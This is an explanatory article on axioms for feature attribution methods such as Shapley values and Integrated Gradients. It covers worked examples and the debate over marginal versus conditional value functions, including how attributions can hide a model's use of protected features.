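# Axioms that require feature attributions to inherit properties of the model and the data

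## What does it mean for an explanation to inherit a property of the model or the data?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a number for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. If a model decides on loans, for example, the attribution might show how far an applicant's income, age and debts each moved their score up or down. Dozens of methods produce attributions, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods rank the features in the same order (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

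Researchers who want a principled way to choose among attribution methods write down axioms, which are conditions that an acceptable method must meet for every model and every input. Many of these axioms require that if the model or the data has a certain property, the explanation has a corresponding one. In this sense the explanation inherits the property. For example, a feature that the model ignores should get an attribution of zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models should be the sum of the attributions for each.

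### Terms

The model is a function $f$ that takes a vector of $n$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns one number, such as the probability of a class. The explicand is the input $x$ whose prediction someone wants to explain. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by noting that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text models. An attribution is a vector $\phi(f, x, x') = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n)$, in which $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$.

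An attribution explains a prediction relative to a baseline, and different baselines suit different users. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. An explanation that attributes the refusal to age does little to help the applicant. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

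### Antecedent and consequent

Sundararajan and Najmi call the property that an axiom assumes its antecedent and the property that it then requires its consequent. With $D$ for the distribution of the data, the general form is

$$P(f, D, x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; Q(\phi).$$

Their example is the dummy axiom, which requires $\phi_i = 0$ if changing feature $i$ while holding the other features fixed never changes the output of $f$.

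Other axioms have an antecedent that relates several models. Linearity requires that if a model $h$ is a weighted sum of two others, $h = af + bg$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for $f$ and $g$. Sundararajan and Najmi also list an axiom about units of measurement. If one model takes a temperature in Celsius, another takes it in Fahrenheit, and the two agree on every actual temperature, then the attribution to temperature should be the same for both.

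An axiom's antecedent can concern the model's behaviour on every conceivable input or only on the inputs in a dataset. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) had labelled records but no access to the classifier that produced the labels. They defined a feature as a dummy if no two records that differ only in that feature have different labels. A small dataset may contain no two records that differ in just one feature, in which case every feature is a dummy by this definition, even those the classifier uses.

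An axiom of this form is conditional, so it does not constrain cases where its condition is false. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for features the model ignores, but it does not constrain the attributions of other features. A method that assigned zero to every feature of every model would explain nothing, yet it would satisfy both the dummy axiom and linearity.

Datta and colleagues proved that, in their setting, this empty method is the only one that satisfies the dummy axiom, additivity (the unweighted version of linearity) and a strong symmetry axiom under which neither the names of the features nor the names of their values matter. Additivity makes a feature's influence on a dataset the sum of its influences on simpler datasets, each with a single record labelled 1. Symmetry makes all those single-record influences equal. If the records labelled 1 are exactly those that match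 some chosen record on everything except feature $i$, then feature $i$ makes no difference to the labels, so its influence must be zero. That influence is also a sum of equal single-record terms, so each term must be zero, and so must the feature's influence on any dataset. Datta and colleagues then replaced additivity with a weaker condition, which led them to measure a feature's influence by counting the times that a change in that feature alone changes the classification.

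### Completeness

Most methods for explaining single predictions avoid the all-zero answer through a requirement of another kind. Completeness, also known as efficiency or local accuracy, is the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness applies unconditionally to every model and every input being explained, and it does not link a particular property of the model to a property of the explanation. It fixes the total that the attributions must add up to, and the conditional axioms restrict how the attributions divide it. Sundararajan and Najmi accordingly describe completeness as part of the framing of the attribution problem. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a check that the attributions account for the score comprehensively. They think it is most valuable when the size of the score matters, not only the top label, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

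*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical properties proposed for explanations. It lists completeness, under the name summation-to-delta, as one measure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation captures what the model does. Completeness is a weak measure of faithfulness, because an attribution that assigned the whole difference in output to a feature the model ignores would still satisfy it.

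### The main methods

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where players who act together divide a joint payoff. Applied to a model, they require a value function $v(S)$, a rule for what the model's output is taken to be when someone knows only the features in a set $S$. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

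The difference in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the amount by which the value changes when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orderings. In any ordering, the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ because each step starts from the value where the previous one ended, so the averages add up to the same total.

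The formula leaves $v$ open. Three choices are common.

- The baseline value function sets the absent features to their baseline values: $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$. The resulting method is Baseline Shapley.
- The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data, ignoring the values of the known ones, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\, f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$.
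- The conditional value function averages only over data that agree with the explicand on the known features: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}_D\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr)$. The resulting method is conditional Shapley.

With the marginal and conditional functions, the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output, which replaces $f(x')$ in the completeness equation. The two functions are the same when the features are statistically independent. When features are correlated, the functions can give very different attributions, and researchers disagree about which to choose, especially for a feature that the model doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does.

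The choice also affects what an axiom about Shapley values means. As Sundararajan and Najmi point out, game theory has only one function, the value function $v$, and no counterpart to the distribution of the data. An explanation involves both $v$ and the model $f$. The classical axioms assume properties of $v$, but a user wants to know what follows from a property of $f$. An axiom about $v$ becomes an axiom about the model only if $v$ has the corresponding property whenever $f$ has the original one. Baseline Shapley meets this condition for the dummy axiom, because if $f$ ignores feature $i$, switching that feature from its baseline value to its actual value never changes $v$.

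Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for deep networks, needs no value function. It starts at the baseline, moves in a straight line to the explicand, and adds up the model's gradient on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the integral of the gradient along a path equals the change in $f$ between the path's endpoints.

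Gradient times input, $\phi_i = x_i \,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, is older and simpler. It extends a practice from linear models, where analysts multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. A network's gradient describes its behaviour only near the explicand, and Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can fail with the one-feature model $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives it an attribution of 1.

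### A worked example

Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 3x_1 + x_1x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. Let the explicand be $(2, 4, 5)$ and the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$. The output is $6 + 8 = 14$ at the explicand and 0 at the baseline, so the attributions must sum to 14 to be complete.

For Baseline Shapley, feature $x_3$ never changes the output, so its attribution is 0 and only the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ matters. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 6, and $x_2$ then raises it from 6 to 14. If $x_2$ comes first, it contributes nothing because it is multiplied by $x_1$, which is still zero. Then $x_1$ contributes all 14. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ an attribution of $(6 + 14)/2 = 10$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $(8 + 0)/2 = 4$.

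For Integrated Gradients, the straight path consists of the points $(2\alpha, 4\alpha, 5\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $3 + x_2$, which equals $3 + 4\alpha$ on the path and integrates to 5. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives 10. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2\alpha$, which integrates to 1, and multiplying by the distance 4 gives 4. Gradient times input uses only the explicand's gradient, $(7, 2, 0)$.

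| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Gradient times input | 14 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

All three methods give the unused feature zero, as the dummy axiom requires. Gradient times input fails completeness because it counts the product term twice, once for each feature in it. For this model, though, it gives exactly the drop in output from setting each feature alone to zero, which is 14 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$.

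Whether Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree depends on the model. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two underlying formulas coincide if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function, which is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, and functions of single features. The model $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ is multilinear, so the methods agree on it. They differ on $x_1^2x_2$. With explicand $(1, 1)$ and baseline zero, Baseline Shapley gives each feature $1/2$, while Integrated Gradients gives $2/3$ to $x_1$ and $1/3$ to $x_2$.

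Changing the baseline changes the attributions even where the methods agree. With $(2, 0, 0)$ as the baseline for the original model, the output starts at 6, only $x_2$ contributes to the increase, and both methods give $(0, 8, 0)$.

We can also compare the value functions on this model. Suppose the data consist of two equally common records, $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 4, 5)$, and we know only that $x_1 = 2$. The baseline value function sets $x_2$ to 0 and returns 6. The marginal one averages the model's outputs at $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$ and returns $(6 + 14)/2 = 10$. The conditional one uses only the record $(2, 4, 5)$, because the other record doesn't have $x_1 = 2$, and returns 14.

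### Origins in cost sharing

The axioms predate the problem of explaining models. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players should divide what they gain by cooperating, and showed that only one division satisfies a short list of axioms. Economists apply the same theory to shared costs. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) states the axioms for costs: the shares add up to the total cost; participants who add equal amounts to the cost of every group pay equal shares; someone who adds no cost to any group pays nothing; and when the same participants share two costs, each one's share of the combined cost is the sum of their separate shares. In attribution, the model takes the place of the cost function, features take the place of participants, and attributions take the place of cost shares. Baseline Shapley generalises the Shapley–Shubik cost-sharing rule, and Integrated Gradients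 generalises the 1974 Aumann–Shapley rule for continuous quantities.

Some of the axioms' appeal comes from the analogy with cost sharing, but not all of the reasons for them apply to models. Cost shares must add up to the bill because the bill has to be paid in full. Nothing similar requires attributions to add up to a model's output, so completeness needs a separate justification there. Sun and Sundararajan also dropped the condition that the function must be increasing, because a model's output may fall as a feature increases, whereas a cost normally rises with demand.

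Štrumbelj and Kononenko were among the first to explain a single prediction by dividing credit for it among the features. In their method, according to Sarpong and Commey, the features' contributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its expected output, and are estimated by sampling to avoid going through every subset of features. Datta and colleagues then used axioms to characterise an influence measure for classifiers, and applied it to the targeting of online advertisements.

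Two 2017 papers made this approach standard. One was *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, in which Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one term per feature, and proposed SHAP, a family of attributions based on Shapley values. They required three properties: completeness, which they called local accuracy; missingness, which gives zero to a feature absent from the input; and consistency, which says that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but then assumed that features are independent to make it easier to compute, which turns it into the marginal value function. Much of the later confusion about which Shapley value a given program computes comes from this step.

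Sundararajan and colleagues studied deep networks and started from two other requirements. First, if the explicand and baseline differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Second, two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. They reported that most methods of the time broke at least one of these requirements. Both papers also offered theorems to show that their axioms single out one method or one class of methods, but later authors have questioned how much those theorems establish.

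### Why researchers turned to axioms

A classifier can be scored against the correct labels, but there are no correct attributions against which to score an attribution method, even when the model is fully known. In the worked example, the model is $3x_1 + x_1x_2$. The term $3x_1$ contributes 6 through $x_1$, but the product contributes 8 through both features together, and nothing in the function determines how to split that 8 between them.

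Sundararajan and colleagues describe problems with the obvious empirical tests of attribution methods. A researcher can alter the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object, but a model may legitimately use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They found that no test they could think of could distinguish between a fault in the attribution method, a fault in the model, and an artefact of altering the data.

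Subhash and colleagues identify a more general obstacle. Researchers can score an explanation that is itself a small model by comparing its predictions with the original model's, but a list of attributions makes no predictions. Tests of its faithfulness therefore usually replace some features with baseline values and measure the change in output, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. One of the strictest tests in their survey, by Ancona and colleagues, requires the attributions in every set of features of a given size to sum to the drop in output when those features are set to their baseline values. In the worked example with baseline zero, the attributions must be $(14, 8, 0)$ for sets of one feature, so gradient times input passes and the other two methods fail. For the set of all three features, the attributions must sum to 14, so gradient times input fails and the other two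 pass. No attribution can pass both versions, because the model contains an interaction.

Axioms avoid this difficulty because a proof that a method satisfies one holds for every model in the theorem's scope and requires no test images or benchmark. Sarpong and Commey add that axioms turn a dispute over which of two explanations is correct into a choice between sets of axioms. The axioms themselves then need defending. In the worked example, four steps lead to $(10, 4, 0)$. Linearity allows us to treat the terms $3x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ as separate models. The dummy axiom gives nothing to features that a term does not contain. Completeness then assigns the 6 from the first term to $x_1$ and leaves 8 from the second to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Symmetry, applied to the baseline value function, divides the 8 equally, since neither feature adds anything to the product without the other. Anyone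 who thinks $x_2$ deserves more than 4 has to say which of these steps they reject.

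## If the model does not use a feature, must its attribution be zero?

The dummy axiom says that it must. If changing feature $i$ alone never changes the model's output, then $\phi_i = 0$ for every explicand.

The requirement seems undeniable, because an attribution is meant to tell us how much a feature contributed to a prediction, and an unused feature contributed nothing: changing its value would not change the output. Many methods satisfy the axiom automatically. Integrated Gradients does because the derivative with respect to an unused feature is zero along the whole path. Baseline Shapley also satisfies it, and so does marginal Shapley (the Shapley value with the marginal value function), which averages Baseline Shapley over baselines drawn from the data. Conditional Shapley violates the axiom, and some researchers think this is the right behavior.

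### How an unused feature gets credit

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, and a model $f = y^2$ that ignores $x$. The data contain three kinds of record.

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f = y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The explicand is the rare record $(5, 5)$. When no features are known, the expected output is $25\epsilon + 2.5(1-\epsilon)$. Only one kind of record has $x = 5$, so learning $x$ reveals that $y = 5$ too, and the expected output rises to 25. Learning $y$ has the same effect. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering therefore gets the whole increase of $22.5(1-\epsilon)$, and the other gets nothing. Each feature gets an average of $11.25(1-\epsilon)$ over the two orderings, which approaches 11.25 as the record becomes rarer. Marginal Shapley gives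 $x$ zero and $y$ the full $22.5(1-\epsilon)$.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used Lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero, and it kept only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement). Conditional Shapley still gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

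Estimating the conditional expectations causes part of the problem. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over training records that matched the explicand exactly on the known features. If all of the explicand's values are unique in the data, any one feature identifies the record, and all features get equal attributions regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made all ten attributions identical. Averaging over records that are close to the explicand avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a record must be to be included.

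The problem remains even when the distribution is known exactly, as an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows. Two binary features are always equal, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally likely, and the model is $f = x_1$. At $(1,1)$, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from $1/2$ to 1, and learning it after $x_1$ changes nothing. Conditional Shapley therefore gives the unused $x_2$ an attribution of $1/4$, the same as $x_1$.

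### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional value function is the wrong one. They treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output, and they distinguish an object's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. We can change the number entered for a person's income without changing anything about the person. If we set some inputs by hand, the remaining ones keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is exactly the marginal value function. If we observed the same values instead, we would also learn something about the other features. The argument does not depend on how income, age or debts affect each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee's account of SHAP treated the marginal function as only a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function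 was correct and that attempts to improve on it made SHAP worse.

One reply is that people who ask for explanations often care about changes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that a change in one feature may cause a change in another, and proposes attributing to each feature its total effect, split into direct and indirect parts. A feature that the model ignores could then get credit for its effect on a feature that the model uses.

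In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) raise a different objection to the marginal function. Computing it requires combining values from different records, and when features are correlated, many of the combined inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The model was not trained to give sensible outputs for them. Frye and colleagues call these inputs off-manifold because they lie outside the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real data are found.

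They tested how much this matters on synthetic data for which they knew the right explanation. In most records, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest attributions. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate. The model's outputs showed that it classed spliced-together ordinary records as outliers, because splicing broke the correlations between their features.

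That experiment shows that marginal Shapley can misidentify what makes a record unusual, but not that it misdescribes the model, which does respond to spliced inputs in this way. The dispute is about whether an explanation should include those responses.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the attributions should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a drug's success wants attributions that are true to the data. The particular model matters little to the biologist, since others might fit equally well.

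They tried both cases. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, and set the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking by marginal Shapley values. This was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its average.

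In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it may not use a gene that affects the response. Conditional Shapley spreads credit across the group, and it recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal Shapley did. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the dummy axiom is "not necessarily a useful axiom in general".

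They also got the benefit by using elastic net regression, a relative of Lasso that spreads its coefficients across correlated features during training. Marginal Shapley applied to an elastic net did about as well as conditional Shapley applied to the Lasso, so a biologist can keep the dummy axiom and change the model instead. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities that conditional Shapley needs took six hours.

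### Why the two aims conflict

Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage of conditional Shapley that two models with the same outputs on the data always get the same explanation. We can state this as an axiom that $\phi(f) = \phi(g)$ whenever $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ that can occur in the data. This axiom is stronger than the requirement that networks computing the same function on all inputs get the same attributions, because it also applies when $f$ and $g$ differ on inputs that cannot occur in the data.

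No method can satisfy this axiom together with the dummy axiom and completeness. Suppose $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the data, and take the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$.

1. The model $g$ ignores $x_1$, so the dummy axiom gives $\phi_1(g) = 0$.
2. The two models agree on all the data, so $\phi_1(f) = \phi_1(g) = 0$.
3. The model $f$ ignores $x_2$, so the dummy axiom gives $\phi_2(f) = 0$.

Both attributions for $f$ are therefore zero. Completeness requires them to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, which is not zero unless $x_1$ equals its baseline value. The same contradiction arises if the average output replaces the baseline output.

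The proof relies on features that determine each other exactly. If every combination of values can occur, two models that agree on all possible data are the same function, and marginal Shapley satisfies all three axioms. But the tension remains in practice. Suppose two binary features are equal in 99% of records and each is 1 half of the time. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ make the same prediction 99% of the time, yet at $(1,1)$ marginal Shapley gives $(1/2, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 1/2)$ for the second. For the model $x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, conditional Shapley gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0.245, slightly less than the $1/4$ it gives when the features are always equal.

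Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, look for a middle way. They start from axioms for the value function that refer to the model and to the density of the data, $p$, together. Their version of the dummy axiom applies only when neither $f$ nor $p$ changes with the feature. They prove that one value function satisfies their axioms:

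$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})\; p(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

This is the baseline value function multiplied by the density at the same input, so spliced inputs that rarely occur have little influence. The resulting method is called Joint Baseline Shapley. The table compares it with the other two methods on the pair of identical binary features, at the explicand $(1,1)$. The joint method uses the baseline $(0,0)$.

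| Method | Attributions for $f = x_1$ | Attributions for $g = x_2$ | Axioms given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | $(1/2,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1/2)$ | Same outputs on the data, same attributions |
| Conditional Shapley | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | Dummy |
| Joint Baseline Shapley | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | $(1/4,\ 1/4)$ | Dummy, completeness |

The joint method has the advantage of being hard to manipulate. Yeh and colleagues show that someone can greatly change a model's marginal, baseline and even conditional attributions by altering the model only on rare inputs. On census data, they fine-tuned a model so that the importance of sex fell sharply under all three methods, but it hardly changed under Joint Baseline Shapley.

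This makes the total less useful, because the method's attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, which mixes how high the prediction is with how common the input is. The weaker dummy axiom also covers very few features, since the density is unaffected by a feature only if all its values are equally likely regardless of the other features. Suppose again that $f = x_1$, but that $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and equals 1 in 90% of records, while $x_1$ equals 1 in half of them. At $(1,1)$, Joint Baseline Shapley gives the unused $x_2$ an attribution of 0.2, only because 1 is a more common value of $x_2$ than 0. Conditional Shapley gives it zero.

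### Proxies for a protected feature

The choice matters in fairness audits. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's postcode and $x_2$ their membership of a protected group, and suppose the two always have the same value in the data. The model $f = x_1$ uses only the postcode.

Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who requires that a model not use group membership. Conditional Shapley would give that feature half of the credit, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see the same behaviour as a possible strength. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, without body mass index, and conditional Shapley still gave body mass index credit because it was correlated with those features. They suggest that the method could likewise reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. They add that a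 simple analysis of correlations could also find proxies for the sensitive feature.

Frye and colleagues show how marginal Shapley can hide this kind of dependence. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, so any bias in the predictions largely remained. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, whereas the conditional importance stayed about the same.

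An auditor needs the marginal value to find out whether a model uses a protected feature, and something like the conditional value to find out whether its predictions vary with that feature. Conditional Shapley values don't show which remedy will work. They are identical for $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$, but removing group membership ($x_2$) from the inputs would force a change in $g$ and not in $f$. Researchers still haven't settled on either value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice of value function a source of controversy and computes both versions for four prediction tasks on US census data.

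### Features that don't matter for one prediction

The dummy axiom requires zero attribution only for features that the model never uses. Shapley values can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that doesn't matter for the prediction being explained, if the model uses that feature for other predictions. Many people would expect that attribution to be zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define this idea using logic in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, but would not if any feature were dropped from the set. A feature is relevant to the prediction if at least one abductive explanation contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples is a classifier with three binary features that returns $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$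 when $x_1 = 0$. At $(1, 0, 1)$ the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant.

With all eight inputs equally likely, as Huang and Marques-Silva assume, the Shapley values are $(-1/4, -3/8, 1/8)$. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions are equal and the choice between them does not affect the result. The irrelevant $x_3$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, so its $1/8$ comes from orderings in which it precedes $x_1$. In those orderings, $x_1$ could still be 0, which would make the output $x_3$, so learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the expected output.

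The example doesn't violate the dummy axiom, since the classifier uses $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$, but it conflicts with how researchers have described the axiom. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an influential statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and points out that irrelevant features are never needed to keep or change a prediction. The counterexamples show that this statement is false if "the prediction" means a single output, but they don't contradict the axiom, which is about the whole function.

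*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance may measure different things. It replies that it is then hard to see what Shapley values could mean without misleading the people who use them. A feature's Shapley value does have a definite meaning, which is the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, with the features revealed in random order. But it is easy to misread $1/8$ as meaning that $x_3$ helped to produce this output, and the objection does not prevent that misreading.

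Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a proof that a method satisfies an axiom may not carry over to a practical implementation, for instance when a program approximates Shapley values, so researchers should check the axioms by experiment. Their three-step test for image classifiers also used features that are unused only in a particular setting.

1. Start from an image of random noise and optimise a patch of pixels until it makes the network predict class $a$.
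2. Optimise another patch so that it activates class $b$ but leaves the score for class $a$ unchanged, both when the first patch is present and when it is absent. This is the null feature.
3. Explain the score for class $a$ on the image with both patches, and measure what share of the total attribution falls on the null feature. The share should be zero.

The test's advantage is that the researchers know which patch matters without guessing what the network uses. But a poor result does not prove that a method breaks the dummy axiom, because the network uses the pixels of the null patch on other images, and the optimisation controls the network's score only when the patch is fully present or fully absent. Integrated Gradients provably satisfies the axiom, but its path passes through faint versions of the patch, which may affect the score for class $a$.

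### Does a zero attribution show that a feature is unused?

The dummy axiom requires that a feature the model does not use get zero attribution. For a single prediction, a feature the model does use can easily get zero too, so a zero or very small attribution does not show that the model ignores the feature, though people often read it that way. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, and marginal Shapley gives zero to any feature of a linear model that equals its average value.

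A zero attribution can also come from contributions that cancel. In Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, discussed above, $x_1$ decides which of the other two features the classifier returns. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 1 and all three features are relevant, but the Shapley values are $(0, 3/8, 1/8)$. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by $1/4$ if only $x_2$ is already known, lowers it by $1/4$ if only $x_3$ is known, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values for many classifiers and found relevant features with zero attributions, as well as irrelevant features that ranked above relevant ones.

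*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges two criticisms of these early examples: they might have been picked from a few unusual cases, and they treat class labels as numbers to be averaged. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) now hold that the fault lies in the value function and that the Shapley value itself is sound.

Shapley values computed from a different function, given in Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier paper, are zero exactly for the irrelevant features. Let $v(S) = 1$ if the values of the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction, and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. The Shapley values are then $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ at $(1,0,1)$ and $(1/6, 2/3, 1/6)$ at $(1,1,1)$. Adding a feature can never lower $v$, so contributions can't cancel, and a feature raises $v$ for some set exactly when it belongs to an abductive explanation.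 However, the attributions always sum to 1, whatever the size of the output. Checking whether a set of values guarantees a prediction can also be very slow for a complex model.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) claims that a corrected definition of SHAP scores overcomes all the previously reported limitations. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva remain dissatisfied with the existing software, and their *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives SHAP as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

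Scientists who use SHAP to select features average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many records and discard the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this is unsafe with the marginal value function, which most software uses, because a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero on every possible record even though the model depends on it. Their example has two continuous features whose values lie on a ring, and they used linear programming to find a function with this property.

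A smaller example works on the same principle. The model's outputs are as follows.

| | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The data consist of four equally common records, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, so the two inputs with output 4 never occur. At $(0,0)$ the average output is $1/2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 and drawing $x_2$ from the data gives an average of 2, and setting $x_2$ to 0 and drawing $x_1$ gives 1.5. The marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ is then

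$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1.5) = 0,$$

and it is zero for the other three records as well. Yet $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ differ only in $x_1$ and have different outputs. On these records $x_1$ alone determines the output, so a scientist who discarded it would throw away the only feature they need. Conditional Shapley, which never evaluates the model away from the data, gives all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$.

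The zeros arise because the two outputs of 4 offset the differences within the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore check the attributions on a larger set of inputs, which contains every combination of the values that the features take separately. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on this set if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature there. In the small example, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 2 at both $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which shows that the model depends on $x_1$.

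The practical remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, which breaks the correlations and produces the missing combinations. With enough shuffled records, the average absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ in the example rises from 0 to 0.75. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version: if a feature's average absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is small, discarding the feature changes the model's output only a little. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for estimating SHAP values, even if its estimates are inaccurate.

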